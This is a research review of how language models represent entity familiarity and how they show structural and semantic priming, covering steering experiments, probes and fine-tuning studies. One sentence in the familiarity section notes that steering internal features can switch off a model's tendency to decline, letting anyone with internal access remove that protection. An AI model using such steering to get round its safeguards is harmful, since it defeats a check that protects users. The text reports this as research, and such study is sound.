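*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a compatible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it. The name "Michael Jordan" suppresses the circuit, so the model answers. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the circuit even when the model lacks the fact in question, so the model invents an answer.

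### Whether the model normally uses the feature

A very large intervention can change behaviour through mechanisms the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether this was true of interventions on Ferrando and colleagues' two features. They reproduced the strong steering effect on 400 questions about unknown entities, raising the share the model declined from 33 to 79 per cent. They then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name and kept its value within its natural range. Even near the top of that range, the share of declined questions rose by just 1.5 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval included zero. A value far outside the range raised it by 12 points.

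Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from one to the other. If R is the share of questions that the model declines,

transferred share = [R(known, with the unknown entity's value) − R(known)] / [R(unknown) − R(known)].

The model declined questions about unknown entities more often than questions about known ones, by 27.7 percentage points. The unknown-entity feature transferred 12% of this difference, or about 3.4 points, and copying values in the opposite direction removed 7%. Neither effect was reliably different from zero. The method can detect larger effects, since a set of 147 grammatical features in another model transferred about 95% of the difference between singular and plural verbs.

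Familiarity may still influence the decision through something other than these features. Che and Li calculated a broader direction from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value transferred 0.89 of the difference in declining, but removing it eliminated only 0.07. In Gemma 2, copying transferred 0.27 and removal eliminated 0.61. Removal may have had little effect in Llama because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate. Gemma's published features are good at detecting whether a name is known, and changing them strongly affects whether the model declines, but they probably account for little of its decision under ordinary conditions.

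*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that steering can stop a model from declining to answer as easily as it can make the model decline. This matters for safety because anyone who can alter the model's internal state can switch off this protection.

### Familiarity, knowledge and the rule for deciding

A string can be familiar to a model that has little information about what it stands for, and the model still needs some rule for when to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity, knowledge and tendency to answer on the same names. It tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. The names were those of 42 famous athletes and 42 obscure ones, plus 42 invented names.

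At every model size, a probe that read the model's internal state before it began to answer scored the famous name above the invented one in at least 99 per cent of possible pairs. The number of tokens alone was enough to tell the two apart in up to 68 per cent of pairs, so tokenisation explains only a little of this result. Famous names are also far more frequent than the others, and matching the names on frequency would remove the difference in fame too.

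The models' knowledge of the famous athletes was much poorer. By a strict standard, the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard, which allowed omissions and answers cut short, the counts were 6 and 33. Yet in 2,520 answers about all three groups, the models declined twice and hedged once. Even the smallest model contained information that a name was unfamiliar, but this information almost never led it to decline.

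*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often decline to describe people they do not recognise, while others always write a confident biography. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) found that models were more likely to invent an answer about an unknown entity when the relation was close to linear, meaning that one simple transformation leads from the internal representation of a subject to that of the answer. Because how often a model declines depends on both the model and the question, it is a poor measure of how many names the model recognises.

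Two names for the same thing can also differ in familiarity. Che and Li, for example, asked about the video game Battlefield Play4Free by its full name and by the abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the complete internal state at the name recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

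*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested the link between form and meaning by giving models a definition and the first piece of the word. The models produced the intended real word in 20 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language. They never produced the intended invented word in 15 of 16 conditions, and did so for only one of 399 words in the other. They produced real words that fitted the definition less well in 11 to 29 per cent of cases, so the first piece probably accounts for some of the successes.

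Non-words can still suggest a meaning to readers. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), Jing Chen, Loca and colleagues compared five models with Italian speakers who had judged which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. Participants often disagreed, so even a model that always chose the majority's answer would have agreed with individual people at most about 71 per cent of the time. FastText, an older program that represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences, reached 66 per cent. The language models reached 49 to 59 per cent, where chance is 50.

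Tokenisation is one possible reason. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian diminutive ending, but splits "silargloipe" into four pieces that have no obvious meaning. Another possible reason is that most of the models learned mainly from English. *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) reports much better agreement in English, where in 85.3 per cent of trials people chose the non-word that language models had predicted. The researchers had selected those pairs because the models showed strong and consistent preferences on them, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

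The rule for deciding is easiest to isolate in a simulation of human lexical decision. Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen (2022), in *How trial-to-trial learning shapes mappings in the mental lexicon*, modelled 78 people who had each judged thousands of words and non-words. The simulation breaks a string into groups of three characters, so "aback" becomes #ab, aba, bac, ack and ck#, where # marks the edge of the word. One set of weights connects these groups to meanings. A separate set connects them to the response "word", and it starts at zero because people rarely meet deliberate non-words outside such experiments. After each trial, the weight of every group in the string changes by

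η (r − d),

where r is 1 if the person answered "word" and 0 otherwise, d is the support for "word" before the update, and η is 0.01. If someone's first answer is "word" to "aback", each of its five groups gains 0.01. "Back" shares three of them and now has a support of 0.03, though the person has learned nothing new about its meaning. The weights for meaning also change, but with a learning rate ten times smaller.

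Heitmeier and colleagues treat this support as one input to a separate decision process. For most participants, a simulation that learned from trial to trial predicted response times better than one that did not. How quickly a participant answers "yes" therefore depends partly on the earlier items in the experiment.

In the model versions of the task, the source of the rule depends on the method. When researchers compare probabilities, they count the more probable string as the choice. A probe learns its rule from labelled examples. Only a prompted model has to apply a rule of its own, and examples in the prompt might shift that rule much as earlier trials do in people. A researcher could test this by using mostly words as examples in one prompt and mostly non-words in another. If the model answers "yes" more often after one of them but its sensitivity, or ability to tell words from non-words,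 stays the same, the examples have changed only its rule for answering.

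## Priming of sentence structure

English has two common ways to describe a gift. "The baker gave the lady the cake" is a double-object sentence, and "The baker gave the cake to the lady" is a prepositional one. People who have just heard a double-object sentence are more likely than usual to use that order again, even when describing a different event, such as a guest throwing a pot to someone. Psychologists call this effect structural or syntactic priming. Kathryn Bock established the standard experiment in 1986, in which a participant hears a prime sentence and then describes an unrelated picture. The effect concerns the arrangement of words, unlike the NURSE and DOCTOR effect, which comes from their associations.

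### From repeated structure to abstract representation

Psychologists use structural priming as evidence that people represent the structure of a sentence separately from its words. The argument runs as follows.

1. The response to a target changes with the structure of the prime, although both versions of the prime have the same content.
2. Something about that structure therefore carries over from one sentence to the next.
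3. Prime and target share no words, meaning or rhythm that could carry over instead.
4. What carries over is a representation of structure that both sentences use, whatever words fill it.

Most experiments have aimed to rule out words, meaning and rhythm as explanations for priming. In people, priming doesn't depend on repeating function words, which are grammatical words such as "the" and "to". Ungrammatical and nonsensical primes also work about as well as normal ones.

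Researchers have two main accounts of how the structure carries over. In the first, using a structure leaves it active in memory for a while, so it is easier to select again. In the second, people constantly predict what they are about to hear and adjust their expectations when they are wrong. On this account, priming is a side effect of the same learning that taught them the language.

The learning and activation accounts each explain some of the evidence. Priming can last across ten intervening sentences, and people with amnesia show it even when their memory of the prime is impaired, which favours learning. But priming is stronger when prime and target share a verb, and this boost fades quickly, as lingering activation would. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) reports that repeating the verb strengthens priming while repeating the subject does not, even when their usual order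 is reversed. Many psychologists combine the two accounts, though Coumel, Ushioda and Messenger (2026), in *Cross-structure variation in first and second language syntactic priming*, say the mechanisms are still debated.

### From retraining to reading the prime

Prasad and colleagues (2019) based their experiment on the learning account. They fine-tuned models on prime sentences, continuing their training so that their weights changed, and then tested how well the models predicted new sentences. The models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and updates a running memory. According to *Towards Human Cognition* (2025), the experiments showed that these models capture abstract features of language beyond single words.

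Prasad and colleagues measured the drop in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. A higher starting perplexity can fall further. If fine-tuning lowers one target's perplexity from 200 to 150 and another's from 40 to 30, both fall by a quarter, but the raw drops are 50 and 10. Prasad and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that assumed a straight-line relationship between the starting perplexity and the drop. In *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) found that this assumption did not hold in their own data.

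They avoided the problem by comparing two primes and keeping the target the same. They also left the weights alone and simply put the prime before the target in the model's context. If T is a target with structure X, and the two primes have the same content but structures X and Y, the priming effect is

PE = log P(T | prime with X) − log P(T | prime with Y).

In this example, the target is "The guest threw the lady the pot". The matching prime is a double-object sentence, and the other prime is a prepositional one. The numbers below are invented natural logarithms.

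| Part of the target | After the double-object prime | After the prepositional prime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest threw the | −17.5 | −17.2 | −0.3 |
| lady | −6.4 | −7.0 | +0.6 |
| the | −1.2 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| pot | −9.0 | −9.2 | +0.2 |
| Whole sentence | −34.1 | −35.5 | +1.4 |

The priming effect is 1.4, so the target is about four times as probable after the matching prime. Because the target is fixed, the measure is closer to tests of human comprehension than to Bock's picture descriptions. Priming is less reliable in human comprehension than in production, since abstract priming does not always appear in reading times and the effect often requires that the prime and target share a verb.

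### Controlling for words and meaning

Sinclair and colleagues used templates to generate about 1.3 million pairs of sentences. The sentences had four structures, which were the two ways of describing a gift, the active and the passive. In the strictest set, prime and target share no nouns or verbs, and none of their words are linked in a large collection of human word associations. For example, "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" precedes a target about a professor, some tea and a band. The gift sentences in each pair also use different articles and prepositions. Passives always need "by", so the researchers could vary only their other function words.

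Most of the models showed some priming for most structures, but only the two largest GPT-2 models showed it for all four. In GPT-2 large, the target was more probable after the matching prime than after the other prime more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance: in 60.5 per cent of cases for actives, 81.0 for passives, 65.4 for prepositional sentences and 72.1 for double objects.

A positive effect for one structure is not enough to show structural priming. In the smallest model trained on dialogue, a passive prime raised the probability of passive targets, but it also raised the probability of active targets more than an active prime did. The model was responding to passive primes in general, which has little to do with shared structure. Testing both structures reveals such a bias because the priming effect is positive for one and negative for the other.

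Sinclair and colleagues then loosened or changed the controls for GPT-2 large:

- **Shared words.** Repeating words strengthened priming considerably. For active and double-object sentences, repeating only the function words had the largest effect of all.
- **Nonsense primes.** After grammatical nonsense such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect shrank for passives and double objects and became negative for actives and prepositional sentences.
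- **Longer phrases.** Adding a phrase to one of the nouns, as in "a lady with a red bag", weakened priming in several conditions, but the effect stayed positive throughout.
- **Several primes.** The effect grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five.

The results with nonsense and with function words differ from the human pattern and suggest that the model relies more on particular words than people do. The results with longer phrases suggest that it also represents sentence structure. Longer phrases change the sequence of word classes but not the overall plan of the sentence, so a model that only continued a sequence like "article, noun, verb, article, noun" should lose the priming effect. The result with several primes is harder to interpret, because Sinclair and colleagues compared up to five matching primes with a single non-matching one. Some of the growth in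 the effect could come from having more sentences of the same general type in the context.

### Where in the sentence the effect appears

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, applied the measure to newer models, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. In the strictest set of gift sentences, the models showed much stronger priming for double-object sentences than for prepositional ones, whereas people usually show the opposite. Only 26 to 38 per cent of the sentences had a positive effect for both structures, and the two effects were strongly negatively correlated (−0.72 to −0.77).

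Part of this correlation is built into the measure. The target in the table and its prepositional counterpart, "The guest threw the pot to the lady", both begin with "The guest threw the". If the double-object prime makes these shared words less probable by 0.3, this counts as −0.3 for one target and +0.3 for the other. This effect can't be structural priming, because these words don't distinguish the two structures.

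Jumelet and colleagues therefore calculated the effect for each token and summed only the effects after the two targets diverge. In the chat version of Llama 2, the correlation weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. The most consistent priming came at the start of the second noun phrase, at "to" in a prepositional sentence and at the second "the" in a double-object one. Jumelet and colleagues had expected some priming one word earlier, where "lady" instead of "pot" already reveals the structure.

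In the token scores, sharing nouns between prime and target increased the priming effect only at the repeated nouns. Both primes contain these nouns, so their presence alone can't explain the increase, but the matching prime also has them in the same positions as the target. A tendency to repeat a word after a similar lead-in would produce this pattern. When prime and target shared a verb, the effect also grew at nouns they did not share. The repeated verb apparently made a noun for a person more probable in one structure and a noun for a thing more probable in the other, which is closer to how repeated verbs strengthen priming in humans.

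In a regression on 30,000 items, words shared by the prime and target were the strongest predictors of priming. Shared prepositions were among the most important, although they have little effect on priming in people. Priming was also stronger after primes to which the model assigned low probability, and when the prime's verb appeared in its less common order. The regressions explained about a quarter of the variance.

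Verb preferences may explain the reversed asymmetry. In these models, most verbs were more likely to take the prepositional order, which makes double-object primes more surprising. This also seems unusual, since some studies of American English find about twice as many double-object sentences as prepositional ones. The test sentences may be partly responsible, because their recipients are full nouns, while the recipient in an ordinary English double-object sentence is most often a pronoun, as in "gave him the cake".

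### Why a rare prime should have more influence

Psychologists treat the inverse frequency effect, the stronger priming by rarer structures, as evidence for learning from prediction error. Suppose a listener expects a double object with probability p and then hears one. A simple error-driven rule changes the expectation by

Δp = η(1 − p),

where η is the learning rate. It is the same kind of rule that Heitmeier and colleagues used to simulate lexical decision. With η = 0.1, a double object after a verb that takes it 80 per cent of the time raises the expectation by 0.02. After a verb that takes it 20 per cent of the time, the increase is 0.08. If part of this change applies to double objects in general, the second prime will have more influence on a target with a different verb. Lingering activation in its simplest form predicts no such difference, because a structure becomes equally active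 whether or not anyone expected it.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used this reasoning to study in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Some theorists have proposed that reading the examples works like a hidden round of training. If so, unexpected primes in the prompt should also influence the model more than expected ones.

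The test used 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of sentences. For each model, Zhou and colleagues calculated how strongly a verb prefers the prepositional order,

preference = P(prepositional) / [P(prepositional) + P(double object)],

averaged over sentences with that verb. They then calculated the same share for the targets that followed each prime verb. The inverse frequency effect predicts that this share falls as the prime verb's preference for the prepositional order rises. A double-object prime with such a verb is more surprising and pushes harder towards double objects, while a prepositional prime is less surprising and pushes less towards the prepositional order. Both slopes should therefore be negative.

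As a check, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on single primes. Fine-tuning is driven by error, and both slopes were negative as expected, though only the slope for double-object primes was reliably negative. The next table gives the slopes without fine-tuning, for sentences with a pronoun as recipient.

| Model | Slope after prepositional primes | Slope after double-object primes |
|---|---|---|
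| GPT-2 small | 0.011 (−0.049 to 0.072) | −0.007 (−0.058 to 0.044) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) |
| GPT-3 | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) |

Zhou and colleagues label the bracketed ranges as 95 per cent intervals, but given their standard errors and 22 verbs, the widths match 99 per cent intervals. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger than it looks. When the recipients are full nouns, every printed interval includes zero, but true 95 per cent intervals for double-object primes would exclude zero in Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.

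All the models showed ordinary structural priming, but only the larger ones showed the inverse frequency effect. In GPT-3, the gap between the two kinds of prime was 18 percentage points. Going from a verb that always takes the double object to one that never does would lower the prepositional share by about 8 points, so the inverse frequency effect is fairly large compared with priming itself. It is less clear whether size is the cause, because the three model families also differ in their training data.

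### What the inverse frequency effect leaves open

Zhou and colleagues conclude that, in the case they studied, in-context learning is a type of error-driven learning, and that the model implicitly computes an error signal during the forward pass. They acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural. Their conclusion depends on the claim, drawn from research on people, that only an error-driven process can produce the effect.

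A system can produce the same pattern by inferring what kind of text it is reading. Suppose the probability of a double object is 0.1 in 80 per cent of texts and 0.8 in the other 20 per cent. Before any prime, the overall probability of a double object is 0.24. One double-object prime makes the second kind of text much more likely and raises this probability to 0.57. A prepositional prime raises the probability of the prepositional order only from 0.76 to 0.86. The rarer structure has about three times the influence, although the calculation uses only Bayes' rule and no gradient descent. One can still call this error-driven in the broad sense that the less expected prime causes the larger change, but the behaviour alone does not establish that the model does something like training while it reads.

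The model could also have learned the pattern from people. Human writers repeat structures, especially rare ones, so a network that predicts their text well has to reflect this. Consistent with this, the LSTMs that Sinclair and colleagues tried showed no notable priming from context. Their training text consisted of shuffled sentences, so they could not learn from it how one sentence affects the next. Zhou and colleagues found no priming in LSTMs either.

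Another, simpler possibility is that verbs that prefer the prepositional order make later prepositional sentences less probable whatever the order of the prime, which would also make both slopes negative. Verbs that take "for", such as "buy", might differ from verbs that take "to", such as "send", in a way that causes this. Using the same verbs in primes with neither structure, such as "A pilot bought a pie", would test this.

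### Priming in the text that models write

The probability a model assigns to a fixed target doesn't show what the model would write. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters complete openings like "The student sent the". The opening came alone, after a prime with one of the two structures, or after a sentence with neither.

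Every model produced the primed structure more often than in any of the comparison conditions, including the one with the opposite prime. Prepositional completions increased more in absolute terms and double objects more in relative terms. For example, if prepositional completions rose from 20 to 30 per cent and double objects from 2 to 5 per cent, prepositional completions would gain more percentage points, but only double objects would more than double. Only the relative comparison agrees with the inverse frequency effect. Log probabilities correspond more closely to the relative comparison, which may explain why earlier studies found a stronger effect for double objects.

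A second program labelled the completions. It agreed with human labels in 86 to 90 per cent of cases overall, but was much less reliable at identifying the two structures being studied. For prepositional completions, it scored 0.52 to 0.72 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. These errors would add noise to the rates, but they are unlikely to explain why all seven models showed priming for both structures.

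Pucci and colleagues also found that primed completions repeated more words and meaning from the prime. They suggest that structural and lexical priming reinforce each other. But some of the repetition comes from the structure itself, because a prepositional completion and its prime usually both have to contain "to" or "for".

Conversations allow a broader but less controlled test. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compared replies by 16 models with the human replies they replaced, at 1,901 points in short English dialogues. A program broke every turn into grammatical rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun". Replies from all 16 models shared more rules with the turn they answered than with a random turn from another conversation, and the difference was larger for rarer rules.

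That looks like the inverse frequency effect, but a reply also shares its topic with the turn it answers, and rare rules may be tied to particular topics and phrases. Models trained to follow instructions reused more of the other speaker's rules than people did, partly because their replies were longer and contained more rules of every kind. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of rules, instruction training lowered the odds of reusing a rule by about 40 per cent.

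### Priming an interpretation

Researchers can also use priming to test whether two sentences call for the same kind of inference. "Fewer than three of the circles are red" is literally true if no circle is red, but people tend to overlook this possibility, a tendency linguists call the neglect-zero effect. The same tendency could explain why "Each circle is red or blue" suggests that there is at least one circle of each colour. If both inferences have the same source, getting people to accept one sentence when a colour is missing should make them more likely to accept the other when a colour is missing.

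In *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026) adapted such an experiment by turning its pictures into written descriptions. Some primes forced the model to choose a picture with an empty case, while control primes did not. The target always paired a "fewer than three" sentence with a picture containing, for example, no red circles. The model could accept this picture or reject it in favour of a hidden "better picture".

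Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 showed the reverse priming effect: an empty case in the prime made them less likely to accept one in the target. GPT-5 nano showed no significant effect. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that these models probably don't have the neglect-zero effect.

For two of the models, the rate of acceptance is better evidence than the absence of priming. Gemma accepted the empty case in about 96 per cent of the targets and GPT-5 nano in about 99 per cent, compared with 39 to 65 per cent for people across the parts of the original experiment. Both models apparently took the sentence literally almost every time, so priming could raise the rate very little. Tanaka and colleagues also excluded 192 of Gemma's 320 runs for poor accuracy on simpler trials and judged their own regression for Gemma inappropriate.

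Llama 4 is harder to classify. It accepted the empty case in 74 per cent of targets in the part of the experiment with "at most two" primes, 72 per cent with "each" primes, 50 per cent with unrelated primes and 30 per cent with "some" primes, which involve a different kind of inference. This grouping is consistent with a shared source. Yet the immediate effect of an empty prime was negative, and it became less negative during the session. Slow adaptation to a whole block of trials may therefore have worked differently from priming by the sentence just before.

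### Copying or abstract structure

Language models are good at continuing patterns in their context, so a model might show structural priming simply because it copies. How much this weakens the evidence for abstract sentence structure depends on what the model copies. If it repeats "to" because the prime contained "to", the effect is no evidence that it represents sentence structure. If it repeats a sequence of word classes, it has abstracted from the words but not necessarily grouped them into phrases. If it can apply the pattern "giver, verb, recipient, gift" to entirely new words, it needs an abstract representation to copy that pattern.

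For the two gift structures, the strictest sentence pairs rule out simple word repetition as the cause of priming, and the longer noun phrases make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from a fixed sequence of word classes. The remaining effect is smaller and less consistent than the headline effects. A further control could use a prime that contains "to" in a different structure, such as "The baker hoped to sell the cake", which has no recipient. If this prime raised the probability of "to" in the target as much as a true prepositional prime does, the word "to" would account for most of the effect.

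Testing priming across languages is another way to remove shared words. A bilingual person who reads the Dutch sentence "De bakker gaf de dame de taart" becomes more likely to use a double object in English. In one set of experiments based on human studies, multilingual language models also showed priming in every test within a language and in most tests between languages. Zhou and colleagues cite this work as a sign that structural priming in large models is robust. *Towards Human Cognition* mentions a later comparison in which transformers outperformed recurrent networks at cross-language priming.

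This is good evidence that models aren't just copying particular words, but Dutch and English arrange these sentences in the same order, so a model could still be copying the sequence of word classes. A multilingual model may also represent the Dutch "aan" and the English "to" so similarly that using one after the other amounts to repeating a word. A stricter test would use pairs of languages that express the same relations in a different word order or without prepositions.

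Changing the model's internal state could separate the explanations more directly. Researchers could use one set of verbs and nouns to find the direction that distinguishes double-object from prepositional primes, then swap its value between two primes made of entirely different words. They could measure how much of the priming effect moves with it, using the method Che and Li used to measure the influence of their familiarity feature. They could also disable the connections that copy random sequences, like the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues mapped, and measure priming again. If priming survived this but disappeared when they erased the structural direction, it would depend on a representation of structure. If priming disappeared along with the ability to copy random words, priming and copying might share some connections, and researchers would still have to check whether those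 connections carry the prime's words or its structure.

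## Priming of word meaning, in context and through training

Researchers have also tested language models for the kind of priming found in the NURSE and DOCTOR experiment. As with sentence structure, some put the prime in the model's context, which leaves the model itself unchanged, while others change the model by training it on the prime, then test it without the prime in context. Both groups call the result priming.

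### A related word before a gap

In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) took their words from the Semantic Priming Project, a public collection of response times from 768 people. Each item has a target, a related prime and an unrelated prime. BERT fills gaps in text, so they placed a single prime before a sentence with the target missing. For the target "pilot", the input was either "airplane. I want to become a ___" or "table. I want to become a ___". They defined facilitation as the target's surprisal after the unrelated prime minus its surprisal after the related one, in bits.

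The sentences differed in how much they constrained the missing word. Many nouns fit "He lost the ___ yesterday", but few fit "She opened the door using a ___". Misra and colleagues measured this constraint as the probability BERT assigned to its most likely word with no prime present, averaged over two sizes of the model. They tested 2,112 items, each in ten sentences of increasing constraint and one neutral sentence that contained no clues to the missing word.

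Priming was strongest in the neutral sentence and shrank as the constraint rose. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a prime cannot lower the target's surprisal below zero. If the sentence alone gives the target a probability of 0.01, its surprisal is 6.6 bits, but at a probability of 0.9 there are only 0.15 bits to remove.

Related primes sometimes made the target word less likely, which arithmetic doesn't explain. Misra and colleagues call this effect distraction. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated prime "meteorite". After the related prime "pork", "bacon" was no longer among the five most likely words, which puts the facilitation at about −4.5 bits or lower. In a sentence about a young artist, the prime "drawing" led BERT to favour repeating "drawing" over "painting".

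It is less clear how common distraction is. On a stricter count, a target was primed only if the related word made it more probable than both the unrelated word and no prime. The share of targets that met this test fell to 49 per cent in the most constraining sentences, which Misra and colleagues interpret as more distraction than priming. But if the three probabilities were ordered at random, the related word would give the highest one only a third of the time, so a share of 49 per cent doesn't establish that distraction had become the usual outcome.

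### Similar meanings and common phrases

In the neutral sentence, BERT's facilitation was largest for synonyms (anger and fury), members of one category (bed and sofa) and opposites (deep and shallow). Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They calculated the cosine of the angle between the GPT-3 embeddings of prime and target, which are vectors designed to capture similarity between words. "Lime" and "lemon" scored 0.35, while "tourist" and "lemon" scored −0.03.

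The embeddings ranked strong associates, weaker associates and unrelated pairs in the same order as human response times from the Semantic Priming Project. The kind of prime explained 29 per cent of the variance in the model and 3 per cent in people. Pucci and colleagues cite this study as a sign that models may be more susceptible than people to priming by word meaning.

The two percentages are a poor basis for that comparison. A cosine is exact, but a response time also depends on attention, fatigue and the target word. Digutsch and Kosinski used the raw response time for each pair, without subtracting the time for the same target after an unrelated prime. Where people seemed much less primed than GPT-3, many of the targets were words like "extrovert", "misunderstand" and "characteristic", and where people seemed more primed, the targets were words like "leg", "top" and "people". Long or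 rare words are slow to recognise after any prime, so the finding that GPT-3 depends more on meaning and people more on association may partly be an effect of word frequency.

Digutsch and Kosinski preferred embeddings because punctuation affects word predictions. GPT-3 gave "race" a log-probability of −10.27 in "car race" and −6.52 in "car-race". Punctuation is less of a problem for Misra and colleagues, who put the same full stop after both primes. The cosine between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so it measures how close the two words are but does not test whether reading one changes the response to the other.

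### The two meanings of "post"

Many words have several meanings, and people tend to retrieve the one they met most recently. After the sentence "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm", they are more likely to respond to "post" with a word like "work" than with one about mail. Psychologists call this word-meaning priming.

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, ran the test on the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and on Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Each model read 44 sentences, then gave an associated word for each of 39 ambiguous words. A third of these words had appeared in one of the sentences in their less obvious meaning. For another third, the sentence had used a synonym instead, such as "job" for "post". The rest had no prime. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the primed meaning.

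| Model | Same word in the prime | Synonym in the prime | No prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Vicuna | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Priming with the word itself raised the share by 20 points in ChatGPT and 17 in Vicuna. Priming with the synonym raised it by only 4 or 5 points, which was not statistically significant in either model. A general shift towards the topic of employment therefore explains little of the effect.

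In *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities*, Gilbert, Davis and colleagues (2018) describe a similar contrast in people, but it depends on the delay. A synonym primes the meaning after 3 minutes but not after 20, while the word itself primes it at both delays. In the model test, the sentences remain in the context throughout, and Cai and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to recent conversation produces the effect. An equivalent human test would leave the sentences on the screen while participants answered.

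The same research group later included this test in a larger benchmark, *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), and reported that models' responses were least human-like on it. People gave the job meaning of "post" 20 per cent of the time after the word itself and 18 per cent after the synonym, while Llama 3.1 70B gave it 52 and 38 per cent of the time. The difference between the two primes, 2 points for people and 14 for Llama, is a better comparison than the raw percentages, because a model may favour the job meaning even without a prime.

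### Repeating the same word

These early results come from models that are now several generations old. In a more recent study, *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) repeated the same word instead of pairing related words. They asked 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters whether nouns like "tiger" and "bus" named living things. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. Seven of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and eight were instruct models, trained further to follow instructions.

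All the base models favoured the correct answer more strongly by the fourth presentation, and the number of words in between made no difference. In most instruct models the gain was smaller and shrank as more words came between presentations, and in two of them repetition lowered the preference for the correct answer. Forty people also did the task with some of the words. Their mean response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds. This gain also shrank with more words in between, but it never reversed. Ren and Wang compare only these patterns, since milliseconds and log-probabilities have no common scale.

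Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, while instruct models evaluate them afresh. But much of the base models' gain may have a simpler explanation. The context was empty when a word first appeared. By the word's second appearance, the context contained the earlier answer for it and at least one example with another word, so the model could copy the answer or learn the format of the task. When they replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15 per cent of their gain. A new word shown at the same point in the session would have been a better control.

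Their causal test is also consistent with copying. They disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier occurrences of the word best predicted priming. In the base version of Llama 3, the gain fell from 6.89 to 2.62, compared with 6.12 after they disabled random heads. In the instruct version, the gain barely changed. The instruct models evidently rely less on these heads, but this doesn't establish that they use a controlled process like the one psychologists describe in people.

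### Training on one odd sentence

In all these experiments, clearing the context removes the prime. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied what remains after a model has been trained on the prime. One of their texts makes odd claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also described human skin, sand and polluted water as vermilion. It completed one sentence by saying that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

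Their dataset, Outlandish, contains 1,320 short texts that the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro helped to write. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords, three for each of four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. Every keyword has 110 texts in 11 categories, which range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words.

Sun and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each text. During ordinary training on other material, the text took one of the eight places in each batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then measured the keyword's probability after unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The priming score is

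S_prime = average over openings of [P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)].

A memorisation score makes the same comparison for the text that the model learned.

Because the score averages ratios, it can be high even when the model rarely writes the keyword. In an invented example, the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 for sand, from 0.0002 to 0.01 for water, and from 0.00001 to 0.003 for skin. The ratios are 100, 50 and 300, so the score is 150. Skin contributes most, although the model would call it vermilion only three times in a thousand. Sun and colleagues therefore also let the model write freely, and the keyword appeared more often.

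### What predicts the spread

The researchers compared eight measurements available before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall surprisal on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability of the keyword in its own text. The lower the probability the model gave "vermilion" at the end of the story, the more the word spread after training. Priming was clear when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little priming above that. This threshold is empirical, and no theory predicts its value.

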